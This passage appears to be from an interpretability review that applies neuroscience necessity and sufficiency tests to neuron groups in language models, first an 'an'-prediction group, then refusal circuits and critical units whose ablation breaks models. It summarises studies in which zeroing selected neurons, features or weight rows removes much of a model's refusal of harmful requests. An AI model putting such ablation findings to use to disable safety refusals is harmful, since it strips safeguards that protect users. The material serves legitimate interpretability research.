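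For each group, Shilov and colleagues choose layers that contain some of its members. They set neurons in those layers to zero at the last token of the prompt and leave the rest of the network running. The table gives the three tests and the results for the six "an" neurons, each of which lies in a different layer between 2 and 14. The medians come from 8,000 randomly chosen passages ending in "an".

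| Test | MLP neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Divergence required | Median for the "an" group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | The group | At least 0.7 | 4.99 |
| Isolation | All except the group and the "always on" neurons | At most 0.2 | 0.053 |
| Layer | All except the "always on" neurons | At least 0.7 | 3.15 |

The layer test is included because the isolation test can be too easy to pass. If the chosen layers contribute almost nothing on some prompt, a researcher can delete everything in them without hurting the model's prediction, and any group of neurons will seem sufficient.

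The removal test does not rule out every such case. Suppose the right word leads a wrong one by 3 logits. In the chosen layers, a group adds 4 to this lead and the other neurons subtract 4, so the lead comes entirely from elsewhere in the network. Removing the group leaves a lead of −1, a divergence of about 1.1, so the group passes the removal test. Keeping only the group leaves a lead of 7, a divergence of 0.14, so it also passes the isolation test. Only the layer test reveals that the group just cancels the other neurons' effect, because deleting all the neurons in those layers leaves the lead at 3.

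### What the four retained neurons do to the claim

Some neurons rank among the five most influential in their layer on more than 20% of prompts, whatever the text is about. Shilov and colleagues call these neurons "always on". The model has 17 of them, including four in the six layers of the "an" group. The team kept them active in both the isolation test and the layer test.

The set that preserved the prediction therefore had ten neurons rather than six. The layer test shows that the other four cannot preserve it by themselves, since the median divergence was 3.15 when they were the only MLP neurons left in those layers. But the team reports no test that kept the six without the four, so the six may not be sufficient alone. The four could be permissive, like the petrol in Anderson and Sternberg's car, in that many predictions may require them even though they have no specific connection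 to "an".

The isolation test silences all but ten of the 86,016 MLP neurons in the six layers. But the model has 32 layers, so about 81% of its MLP neurons keep working, as do all its attention modules. The claim is that six neurons can stand in for the MLP blocks of six layers, not for the whole network.

Within those limits, the effect is large. The intact model gave its preferred word an average probability of 0.57. That probability changed by an average of 0.42 when the team removed the six neurons, and by only 0.08 when they kept the six and the four. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect, but this is a fairly weak control because a neuron chosen at random from 86,016 probably does little at any given token.

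Removing the six neurons did more damage than removing nearly everything in their layers, with a median divergence of 4.99 compared with 3.15. This suggests that without the six, the other neurons in those layers on balance push towards the wrong words. The remaining attention heads in GPT-2 did much the same when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed only the known circuit.

The group is not necessary after every "an". Removing it made little difference to common expressions such as "to give you an example", where the phrase may be enough to determine the next word. The full group that the algorithm found passed all three tests on 20,339 passages, 99.7% of which ended in "an". This is good evidence that the group has a consistent role, but it is not quite a test of specificity. The 20,339 would exclude any passage where removing the group badly disrupted some other prediction but keeping only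 the group failed to preserve it. Removing the six neurons on passages that end in other words, and measuring the divergence there, would show whether their effect is specific to "an".

### What zero removes

The team set neurons to zero and tried no other replacement values. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how this can mislead. Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, had to choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced its margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But when Yavuz replaced the activity of the 12 neurons with their activity on other capital questions, the margin barely changed.

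The reason is that these neurons were almost equally active on every question. Their typical activity was 2.53, and it typically varied by only 0.12 between questions. Zeroing the neurons removed a steady signal that the model relied on and that was normally always present, but Yavuz found no evidence that this signal carried information about any particular capital.

A steady signal of this kind is unlikely to explain the "an" group, because it would probably matter after many other words too. A direct check would be to copy the six neurons' activity from a passage ending in "a" into the matching passage ending in "an". If the model then preferred "crucial", the neurons' activity would have to depend on which article ended the passage.

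There is also some evidence that zeroing is often harmless. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares zero and mean ablation on groups of neurons chosen by two methods. With one method, the average necessity score was 0.49 under both kinds of ablation. With the other, it was 0.50 under zero ablation and 0.45 under mean ablation. The gap was wider in two Llama-3.2-3B models, where switching to mean ablation lowered the scores from 0.49 to 0.36 and from 0.48 to 0.39. Shilov and colleagues studied a larger, related model, so zeroing may exaggerate necessity in their results too. But the "an" group exceeds the removal threshold by enough that a moderate exaggeration would not change the verdict.

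### Removing the six neurons in every combination

Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons, including the empty one, on 100 passages where the group passes. As in the isolation test, they set the other MLP neurons in the six layers to zero, and they then removed members of the group as well. Each member is in a different layer, so its layer number identifies it.

The last column of the table comes from a simple invented model in which the wrong words lead by 4.5 logits without the six neurons. The layer-14 and layer-5 neurons each add 4.5 in favour of the right words, the layer-12 neuron adds 2, and the other three add 2.4 in total. If the right words then lead by *m* and the intact model is certain of a right word, the divergence is log(1 + e^(−m)).

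| Members of the group still active | Mean divergence measured | Divergence in the invented model |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| All except layer 14 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.01 |
| Layers 14 and 5 only | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Layers 5 and 12 only | About 0.2 | 0.13 |
| All except layers 14 and 5 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| All except layers 14, 5 and 12 | 2.20 | 2.22 |
| None | 4.56 | 4.51 |

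The layer-14 neuron looks either dominant or irrelevant, depending on whether the other five are present. Restoring it alone lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68, which is 86% of the improvement from restoring all six. Removing it from the full group barely changes the divergence, because the other five are enough. This resembles the circuit in which either of two units can produce the behaviour.

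Removing any one of the six neurons leaves the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing the most damaging pair, the neurons in layers 14 and 5, raises it to 0.65, just under the team's threshold of 0.7 for necessity. So on average, no single neuron or pair is necessary on these passages. Removing the layer-12 neuron along with that pair raises the divergence to 2.20.

The group is also larger than necessary. The neurons in layers 14 and 5 preserve the prediction almost as well as all six, and those in layers 5 and 12 come close to the 0.2 limit without the strongest neuron. The layer-14 neuron alone falls well short of that limit, despite its large effect.

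Shilov and colleagues describe the pattern as "redundant voting", in which the neurons make unequal but partly interchangeable contributions. The invented model shows that simple addition can produce this pattern. Once the right words have nearly all the probability, further support for them changes little, so losing one neuron can have almost no effect even if no other neuron becomes more active. The model's contributions were chosen to fit the measurements, so its match with them is not independent evidence for this explanation. Recording the surviving neurons after each removal would show whether any of them compensates.

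Two features of the experiment may affect how redundant the six neurons appear. The other neurons in the six layers were already silenced, and in the intact model they could either compensate for a missing member of the group or make its loss more harmful to the prediction. The team also used only passages on which the six neurons could preserve the prediction, so the group probably supported it more strongly than necessary. Losing one neuron might matter more on a passage where the group barely succeeded.

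Yavuz found a similar relationship between redundancy and the model's confidence in another task. Three small models correctly answered "Scar" when asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Their answer changed to "Simba" when Yavuz copied in the activity of 12 neurons from a question asking who the main character is. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that as few as four neurons were enough to change the answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

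Across similar questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could often each change the answer. Among the cases where the full group succeeded, this happened in 13 of the 15 where the original answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the 4-logit cut-off after seeing some of the data, so the exact contrast is tentative, but a difference in this direction makes sense because a smaller lead takes fewer neurons to overturn.

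Not every group that Shilov and colleagues found is redundant. One group of seven neurons, in layers 23 to 27, helps the model repeat names from earlier in a passage. In a text about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the intact model gave "Delta" a probability of almost 100% as the next word, but without the group it rated "location" as more likely. The mean divergence was 0.05 when the team kept all seven neurons, but removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised it to 7.37. If a word's probability had been 100%, a divergence that large would mean it had fallen below 0.1%. Under these conditions, the layer 23 neuron passes the removal test by itself, and the other six cannot replace it.

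### A command system within its layers

The "an" group has the structure that Kupfermann and Weiss described as a command system. Removing the whole group disrupts the behaviour, but removing any one member does not. A researcher who tested the neurons one at a time would therefore reject all six. In the copying group, by contrast, at least one member is individually necessary.

Of the six neurons, the one in layer 14 looks more like a command element than a modulatory one, because it restores much of the correct prediction without the other five. But the comparison is loose, because Shilov and colleagues never activated the neuron in a context where it is normally inactive.

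Anderson and Sternberg suggest describing cells like these as "necessary and also sufficient, as a population", which avoids claiming anything about individual cells. The description would suit the "an" group well if "sufficient" meant the same thing in both fields.

### Keeping a group is not the same as driving it

Anderson and Sternberg explain that, in genetics, a gene is sufficient for a process if added activity makes the process happen to excess, or at a time or place where it normally would not. The 1978 stimulation test follows the same logic. In the isolation test, however, the passage still ends in "an", the usual trigger, and the six neurons respond to it as they normally do. The test therefore shows that the model can still make the prediction without most of the neighbouring neurons, but not that the six can produce vowel-initial words without "an".

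*Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour* reports the kind of test that is missing here. Biologists used light to activate neurons in zebrafish larvae that had no prey to hunt. Activating one neuron could set off a hunting sequence, in which the larva converged its eyes and made a series of turns and swims. This happened in only about 20% of trials, after an average of about 4 seconds. Activating the whole population reliably started a hunt within about 80 milliseconds.

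The evidence for necessity was weaker, because destroying about 90% of the labelled cells reduced hunting but didn't abolish it. The surviving cells may explain the remaining hunting, since even one neuron can sometimes start a hunt. The removal test was therefore incomplete, though stimulation gave strong evidence that the zebrafish group is sufficient. The "an" group has a strong removal result but no stimulation test.

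A group of neurons can pass the isolation test but fail the stimulation test. Let G be the group's activity and T a signal that "an" sends through other layers, and suppose the model follows the rule only if both are present, so that the output is min(G, T). With "an" in the prompt, both are 1. Removing the group gives min(0, 1) = 0, and keeping it while deleting its neighbours gives min(1, 1) = 1, so the group passes the removal and isolation tests. If a researcher activates the group after a different word, T is 0 and the output is min(1, 0) = 0, so the group fails the stimulation test.

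The reverse is also possible. Driving Liu's addition neuron makes the model multiply. But the model probably wouldn't multiply if we kept that neuron and deleted the other MLP neurons around it, because ordinary arithmetic seems to depend on hundreds of neurons per layer.

A researcher could easily run a stimulation test of the "an" group by recording the six neurons' activity after "an", setting them to those values after "the", and measuring how much probability moves to words that begin with a vowel sound. "The" is a better choice than "a" because it can precede both vowel and consonant sounds. After "a", the model already favours consonant sounds, so a negative result might only mean that this opposing signal was stronger. A positive result after "the" would bring the group much closer to the 1978 standard.

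Isolation is a common way to test groups of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, evaluated circuits with two scores. Let *m* be the lead of the right verb form over the wrong one, such as "are" over "is". If *C* is the circuit, *M* the intact model and ∅ the model with all its candidate units replaced by their averages, then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

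m(C) is the lead when only the circuit keeps its natural activity. Completeness uses the same formula but removes the circuit and keeps everything else. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness, because it preserves the whole lead, and 0 for completeness, because the rest of the model preserves none of it. In the same Llama model, about 200 MLP neurons came close to both scores on subject–verb agreement. This test is broader than the one for "an" because it replaced the other MLP neurons throughout the network rather than in six layers. But every prompt contained a subject for the verb to agree with, so this test also measures sufficiency by isolation.

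Arora and colleagues also changed the activity of one neuron that seemed to make the model name a capital city. They asked the model for the capital of the state containing a given city and scaled the neuron's activity between zero and twice its ordinary value. On most questions, some setting changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state. This shows that the neuron affects the answer at fairly ordinary levels of activity, but not that increasing its activity would make the model name a capital when nobody had asked for one.

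### How many predictions small groups explain

The "an" group is one of the best examples among thousands. For 10.3% of the new passages, Shilov and colleagues found at least one group that passed the three tests, though that group may account for only one layer's contribution to the prediction. The share falls to 8.7% if one group must account for at least four layers together, and to 3.3% for at least twelve.

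Some of this coverage could be luck, since many groups and combinations of layers were tested on each passage. To estimate how much, the team shuffled neurons between groups while preserving each group's size and layers. In a smaller experiment, the shuffled groups covered about 3% of passages, compared with about 10% for the real ones. A shuffled group may sometimes pass because it still contains one very influential neuron, like the one in the copying group. But chance is not a plausible explanation for the "an" group, because that group passed on thousands of passages that nearly all had the same ending.

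Many of the groups have narrow functions. A language model sorted the groups from one run of the clustering algorithm by what they appeared to do, and put 42.3% in a class for common phrases, such as "each other". Another 19.5% lowered the probability of a particular word. Only 2.9% of the groups dealt with grammar, but they accounted for 15.3% of the passages that the sorted groups covered, because rules such as the one for "an" apply often. The team warns that some of these labels may be wrong or too broad.

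The remaining 90% of passages may depend on larger groups, or on small ones that the method missed. The method scores and removes neurons only at the last token, so it cannot find a group whose members act at different positions. In "2+5=", for example, some neurons might process the numbers where they occur and others might add them at the equals sign. This matters less for "an", because the article is the last token and the behaviour is the choice of the next one. The test could entirely miss a behaviour that takes longer to appear, like the multiplication in Liu's experiment.

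## Groups of neurons and features behind refusal

None of the six "an" neurons is necessary on its own for the model's prediction, but the group is. Refusal might work the same way. A group would count as a command system only if removing all of it stopped refusals and activating it at ordinary levels made the model refuse harmless requests. Several teams have looked for such groups, but most ran only one of these tests.

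### Removing a thousandth of the neurons

Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, picked the 0.1% of MLP neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts in eight chat models. They set these neurons to zero and counted refusals of 100 harmful requests.

| Model | Refusals before removal | Refusals after removal | Net loss |
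|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90 | 34 | 62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84 | 47 | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 34 | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86 | 18 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 93 | 12 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 | 58 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87 | 2 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78 | 8 | 90% |

The group comes close to passing the removal test in Qwen2.5-7B and clearly fails it in Qwen2.5-3B. The share of refusals lost depends on how strongly the requests trigger refusal as well as on how much the group contributes, so a loss of 36% doesn't mean that the group supplies 36% of the signal. Suppose a model refuses whenever a signal exceeds 6, ten harmful requests produce signals of 7, 8 and so on up to 16, and the group contributes 4 to each. Removing the group brings four of the signals down to 6 or below, so 40% of the refusals disappear. If the requests were more flagrant and produced signals of 11 to 20, the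 model would still refuse all of them without the group.

A partial loss of refusal shows that the group contributes to refusal and that the model can often refuse without it. The remaining refusals could come from neurons that the selection missed, from backup components, or from a refusal signal that was strong enough to stay above the threshold without the group.

The selection does seem to matter. In a separate comparison, Herring and colleagues chose the neurons using 8 prompts of each kind instead of 100. Removing this group from Llama-3.1-8B cut refusals from 88.9% to 5.1%, a 94% reduction instead of 62%. However, the two experiments are hard to compare, because the intact Llama-3.2-1B refused 90% of requests in one and 43.4% in the other. They attribute such gaps to the smaller set of selection prompts, but the choice of neurons can't affect an unaltered model, so something else must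 have differed.

The team detected refusals by keywords. When another model rated the replies for compliance, removal raised the scores by an average of 31% in the Qwen models but only 6% in the Llama models. In the Llama models, many of the refusals were probably replaced by replies that still didn't help. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, stayed within a point of the original on average, so the removal did little general damage.

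Herring and colleagues also doubled the neurons' activity, but their example is a question about picking a lock, which the models already refused to answer. With the activity doubled, Llama-3.2-1B refused more firmly and Qwen2.5-3B produced repetitive text. They report no such test on harmless requests, so there is no evidence that the group is sufficient for refusal. Doubling would be a poor way to test this, because a neuron that is barely active on a harmless prompt stays barely active when its activity doubles.

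### Whether the rankings find the right neurons

Which neurons are included in such a group depends on the method used to rank them. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) audited seven ranking methods by zeroing rows of weight matrices. Each row produces one number in a module's output. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the rows that one method linked to refusal feed the hidden layer of an MLP block, so zeroing them amounts to removing neurons.

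They first zeroed the 30% of rows that each method ranked as least important, which should do relatively little harm if the ranking is right. They measured the harm by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. In Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose to 98 with a ranking based on gradients and to 139,874 with one based on average activity. Yet the activity ranking was more reproducible, which shows that a highly stable ranking can still be wrong. Activity rankings from 8 and 128 text samples had a correlation of 0.994, compared with 0.965 for gradient rankings.

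In the second audit, which concerned refusal, the team removed rows that promote compliance, rather than rows that promote refusal, and checked whether the model refused more harmful requests. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen rows in each layer. The table gives the results for one ranking method in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Kind of harmful request | Refusals after zeroing the selected rows | Average after zeroing random rows in the same layers |
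|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The intact model refused 48.8% of the hateful requests, so removing random rows lowered refusal, while removing the selected rows raised it. This is strong evidence that the method's choice of rows within each layer matters, but it doesn't show that the effect is limited to refusal. The medical and legal edits zeroed about 10% of all rows and reduced the model's accuracy on school mathematics to zero. Even the edits for hate and crime lowered that accuracy by 22 to 34 percentage points.

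Eswar and colleagues call the selected rows "sufficient" for refusal, but they silenced the rows rather than activating them. In the 1978 scheme, the resulting increase in refusal is closer to showing that the rows are necessary for compliance. Two ranking methods both produced edits that increased refusal, although their lists shared only 3 to 6% of their rows, so many different removals can evidently make the model more likely to refuse. The team explicitly doesn't claim that any of these rows are necessary.

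One of the failed rankings is closer to a removal test. Zeroing rows with high average activity cut refusals of hateful requests from 48.8% to 12.4%. Eswar and colleagues suggest that these rows include general machinery that refusal relies on, which would make them permissive, like petrol in a car.

### A group that researchers also drove

The best candidate for a command system is the group of 50 neurons that Liu and colleagues identified in Qwen3-4B in *Perturbation Probing*. When they copied the neurons' activity from harmful prompts into runs on six harmless prompts, the model refused all six. Copying the activity kept each neuron within its natural range.

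To test necessity, they zeroed the group and measured how much higher the model scored words that open a refusal than words that open a compliant reply. On 200 new harmful prompts, this gap shrank by 56.6%, while zeroing 50 random neurons in the same layers changed it by 0.2%. Zeroing only the ten highest-ranked neurons reduced it by 1.8%, so a researcher who tested only those ten would have missed the group's effect.

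Six harmless prompts are a very small sample, and the removal result depends on what counts as refusal. On the main set of harmful requests, removal mostly changed how the model declined. In 57% of cases, the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning, such as that the request was illegal and unethical. It almost never complied. However, in a shorter check on the prompts used to find the neurons, the paper counts 12 of 14 refusals as having become compliant. That check stopped each reply after 60 tokens, which may explain part of the difference. The 50 neurons may be a command system for the stock refusal, but they are not necessary for withholding help.

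The neurons in the general group don't support refusal on every subject. When the team removed them, the replies to 7 of 17 prompts about suicide changed from unclear answers to refusals. When the team repeated the search with prompts about suicide, the general group's highest-ranked neuron was not among the top 500.

### Features that wake when others go silent

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took 861 harmful prompts and, for each one, searched for a small set of sparse-autoencoder features whose removal would turn the refusal into a harmful reply. This succeeded 70% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B and 33% of the time in Gemma-2-2B. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active features produced no harmful replies in Llama and five in Gemma.

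Across all prompts, these sets contained 110 distinct features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. The team fitted a separate set to each prompt rather than removing all of these features every time. A set fitted to a single prompt is weaker evidence for a command system than a fixed group that works on new prompts.

Many of the selected features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma, were inactive on the prompts for which the search had picked them. When the team zeroed only the other features, the number of successes fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though zeroing an inactive feature should change nothing. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the inactive features are backups that become active once the others are removed.

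In Llama, 74% of the backups became active on the fixed tokens of the chat template, and about 97% of those did so on the token that marks the beginning of the text. These models pass information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so activity at the first token can't be a response to a harmful request that comes after it. The features may support refusal in some general way, or they may reflect a state that the removal has distorted. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, excluded this token because its activity is abnormally large and they found it uninformative. Gemma's backups were active on a wider range of tokens, so the evidence for true backups is better in Gemma.

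The team also artificially activated the backup features while the models answered five harmless requests. The extended version of the paper, *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025), gives the replies at several activation strengths. The table describes Gemma's replies to three of the requests.

| Dose | Benefits of meditation | How to make pasta | Twenty prime numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Describes meditation as potentially harmful | Ordinary recipe | Ordinary list |
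| 10 | Calls it illegal and declines to answer | "A Recipe for Disaster" | Ordinary list |
| 20 | Makes little sense | Declines to help | Gives "2", then declines |
| 30 | Broken sentence about illegality | Broken sentence | Gives "2", then a broken sentence |

Driving the backups sometimes produced a clear refusal in Gemma, but never for more than two of the five requests at any one dose. In Llama, the closest result to a refusal was a repeated "no" as the text broke down.

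Removing the selected features also damaged Llama more generally. Its average prediction error on a large collection of varied text rose from 2.46 to 3.35, while removing the refusal direction left it at 2.46. If the error uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct next token fell to 41% of its former value. Some of Llama's lost refusals may be a side effect of this damage. Gemma's error rose less, from 3.40 to 3.55.

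Redundancy also varies between models at the level of whole modules. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, removed the refusal direction from the output of individual attention modules and MLP blocks. In four models, removing it from 28 to 48% of the earlier modules had 88 to 101% of the effect of removing it from the residual stream. When they removed it only from the remaining modules, the rate of harmful replies was 1.6% in Gemma-2-2B but 34.6% in Qwen3-4B. The remaining modules in Qwen3-4B are therefore a substantial additional source of the refusal signal.

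### From harm to refusal

Yeo and colleagues tried to separate features that detect harm from those that produce refusal. They compared the features that mattered for seven kinds of harmful request. They treated the features that mattered for all seven kinds as refusal features (seven in Gemma-2-2B and ten in Llama-3.1-8B) and the others as harm features.

Forcing the harm features to negative values cut the activity of the refusal features by about half in both Gemma and Llama. Doing the same to a random set of features 100 times larger cut it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. Forcing features negative (counter-driving) does more than switch them off, so this result doesn't show that the harm features are necessary, but it does show that they influence the refusal features.

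Recordings from Llama support the distinction between harm features and refusal features. When a disguised wording of a harmful request avoided a refusal, activity was 40% lower in the refusal features than for a plain wording, but only 10% lower in the harm features. In Gemma the drops were 73% and 49%, so the separation is less clear. Pinning selected features at positive values also made both models refuse harmless requests, but the selected sets included both kinds of feature, so the test doesn't show which were responsible.

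In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) looked for features ten layers before the refusal direction in Gemma-2-2B that would most increase that direction's activity. For one prompt, "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", which the model normally answers, the top feature responds to sexual content. When they added this feature to the prompt at its highest recorded activity, the model refused and cited its rules on sexually explicit content. Adding a feature for domination made it refuse on the grounds that hugging without consent is assault.

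The wording of the refusal changed with the feature while the prompt stayed the same, so the features must affect at least what the model writes. A commenter on the post objected that the wording is weak evidence about the cause of a refusal, because a model may first decide to refuse and then invent a reason.

Such a feature can be sufficient for refusal on some prompts but necessary on very few. In an invented example, the model refuses when the refusal direction's activity exceeds 30, and the sexual-content feature adds 10 to that activity. The hugging prompt starts at 25, so adding the feature raises the total to 35 and the model refuses. A request for a cake recipe starts at 5 and reaches only 15, so the model still answers.

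Removing the feature doesn't change the model's response to a request for a bomb, because the refusal signal comes from other features. An explicit and violent request might reach 50 with the feature active and 40 without it, so the model refuses either way. The feature is necessary for refusal only when it is active and the total is above 30 but no higher than 40.

Lee and colleagues wrote their prompts to be close to this borderline, and they report no removal test. They suspect that their method would find less on prompts that the model already refuses, because the refusal signal may be saturated there. Their results show that an early feature can make the model refuse a borderline prompt, but not how often such features determine whether it refuses in ordinary use.

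### Command elements, modulatory elements and sensory inputs

No group of neurons or features has yet passed both the necessity and sufficiency tests for refusal in the sense of withholding help. Even so, the candidates loosely fit the roles that Kupfermann and Weiss defined, with sensory inputs added as another role.

| Role | Candidates | Reason | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command elements | The 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B; the refusal features that Yeo and colleagues identified | Driving the 50 neurons together at natural values caused refusal | They may only produce the words of a refusal |
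| Modulatory elements | Llama's backup features; the rows that Eswar and colleagues silenced | They change how readily the model refuses, but driving the backups alone yields at most a fragment | The backups may be a side effect of removal, and nobody drove the rows |
| Sensory inputs | The sexual-content feature; the harm features | They respond to the content of a request and raise the refusal signal | Their labels may be wrong |

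The most serious doubt is whether the 50 neurons are command elements, because they all lie in the last fifth of the network, where a unit might resemble a motor neuron more than a command neuron. Khindkar and Povarova found that the features that best distinguished harmful requests in Gemma-2-9B concerned topics such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions at layer 9, but apologies and safety warnings at layer 31. In a small Qwen model, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* traces the refusal direction's causal effect to one feature that writes the opening word.

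The role of the neurons that Herring and colleagues removed is even harder to determine, because nobody has artificially activated them on harmless requests. In Llama-3.2-1B, 87% of the 200 neurons that best distinguished harmful from harmless prompts were in the last three layers, but so were 86.5% of those that the same method picked for naming capital cities. Their position near the output is therefore weak evidence about their role in refusal.

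The labels of sensory features need caution too. Prakash and colleagues asked three people which kinds of harm a sample of 70 features represented, and the answers matched the features' recorded activity only 13% of the time. Gemma's backups are also hard to classify as modulatory elements, because driving them sometimes produced a complete refusal.

Activating only the refusal features identified by Yeo and colleagues would help settle the main doubt. A researcher could set these features to the levels they normally reach during a refusal, but on harmless requests, while holding the harm features at their usual values, and then read the whole reply. A coherent refusal would indicate that the refusal features are command elements, while an apology followed by an answer would indicate that they are closer to the motor output.

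## Ablations that break the whole model

Some of the removals that changed refusal also damaged other abilities. The heaviest edits by Eswar and colleagues, for example, reduced a model's accuracy on school mathematics to zero. If the damage is so severe that a model can no longer write a sentence, a count of its refusal phrases falls to zero, just as it would if a researcher had removed a unit that controls refusal.

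### Removing 336 attention heads in turn

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, looked for attention heads that refusal depends on in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model with 28 layers of 12 heads each. Kwon zeroed each of the 336 heads in turn while the model wrote its replies, and the refusal rate never changed.

A result this uniform could mean that the code wasn't altering the model. Kwon first tried removing a whole layer of attention, but refusal stayed at 100%, which left the question open. Kwon then compared the model's scores for every possible next token before and after a removal. Removing one head moved this list of scores by a distance of about 23, and removing all the attention in layer 12 moved it by about 123, so the code was altering the model even though the model still refused. One head's effect was small, though. The model's vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens,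 so a distance of 23 means that each score typically changed by about 0.06 (23/√150,000).

Kwon then removed attention from the first layer, the first two layers, and so on. Removing it from the first layer alone reduced the refusal score to zero, because the model replied with strings such as "silly silly noble glorious". With attention removed from every layer, the model gave the same string of gibberish to every prompt, harmful or harmless. None of these removals met Kwon's criterion for selectivity, which requires the model to go from refusing harmful requests to answering them coherently, without comparable damage to its replies to harmless ones.

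Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter model with heavy safety training, gave a similar result. Kwon removed the attention from each of its 40 layers in turn and tested 16 requests that the intact model refused. Only removing it from the first layer had a large effect, reducing refusals from 16 to 11. The replies also became more repetitive. Their coherence score, based on the share of distinct tokens, was 0.69, compared with 0.94 when a jailbreak made the intact model comply. Kwon stored no replies from this test, so nobody can check whether the five that weren't refusals were answers or gibberish.

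Kwon takes these results as evidence against a compact refusal circuit made of heads or layers. They show that no single head is necessary in the small Qwen model. But removing heads one at a time cannot rule out a small group spread over several layers whose members compensate for one another, as the name-writing heads in GPT-2 do. Kwon also tested only attention, not MLP neurons or sparse-autoencoder features. The results are compatible with those on the refusal direction, because removing a direction takes one component out of every module's output, whereas removing a head takes out that head's whole output.

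### Three units in a 72-billion-parameter model

A much smaller removal can also make a model produce gibberish. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for the smallest set of units a model cannot work without. They added random noise to the input 100 times and ranked units by how much their activity changed. They then zeroed units from the top of the list until perplexity rose at least tenfold. Across 21 models, this took 3 to 45 units.

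Ablating just three neurons, out of more than 1.1 billion by the paper's count, was enough to break Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from about 10 to 22,400. When asked for the capital of France, the model produced a jumble of Chinese characters, brackets and slashes. It scored zero on all seven benchmarks, which covered science, programming, mathematics, factual knowledge and following instructions. The paper also reports a perplexity rise of 20 orders of magnitude in Gemma-7B.

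One of the benchmarks has four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%. The model scored zero because it could no longer write answers in a recognisable form. The result doesn't show whether it had also lost the knowledge behind them.

Qin and colleagues did not measure refusal, but a phrase counter would find no refusals in the replies. A safety classifier would probably still rate the replies as safe, because they contain nothing harmful. These units are necessary for refusal only because they are necessary for every coherent reply. Removing the same three units from the base version of the model, which has had no safety training, raised its perplexity from 5.5 to 51,351, so safety training did not create the dependence on these units.

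Most of these critical units lie in the "down projection" of an MLP block (its second matrix, W₂) and appear to be single coordinates of its output. They are not neurons in the usual sense, which are entries in the block's hidden layer. The 72-billion-parameter model has only about 2.4 million hidden-layer neurons, so the figure of 1.1 billion must include many other values. Hidden-layer neurons also seem to matter less. In three small models, zeroing the 1,000 highest-ranked entries in the matrices that feed the hidden layer never raised perplexity above 500, while zeroing three or four critical units raised it above 380,000.

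The critical units fail as a group. Two small Llama models have four each, and the team measured perplexity after removing every combination.

| Critical units removed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Removing these units one at a time would have almost no effect, as Kwon found with attention heads. The units are redundant, like those in a command system, but they don't control any particular behaviour.

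Nobody has established why so few units matter so much. Qin and colleagues offer two possible explanations but tested neither. They suggest that the down projection is a bottleneck, because it compresses the long hidden layer into the shorter residual stream, and that the critical units can compensate for one another until all of them are removed. They also mention a possible link with attention sinks. In many models, attention heads that find no useful information direct most of their attention to the first token, where a few activations are extremely large.

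In one experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, halving the activity of the seven critical units barely raised perplexity, from 5.5 to 6.1. Cutting it to 30% of its normal value raised perplexity to 2,194, and cutting it to zero raised it to 3.85 million. Reversing its sign raised perplexity only to 26. The size of these activations therefore seems to matter much more than their sign.

This would fit the link with attention sinks. Normalisation divides the stream by a quantity computed from the squares of its entries, so one huge entry, positive or negative, shrinks all the others, and setting it to zero lets them grow. Qin and colleagues report that the normalisation values stayed the same in every layer, which would count against this explanation. But a change of exactly zero is hard to reconcile with an altered stream, so they may have measured the fixed weights of the normalisation step instead.

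### A transistor for Donkey Kong

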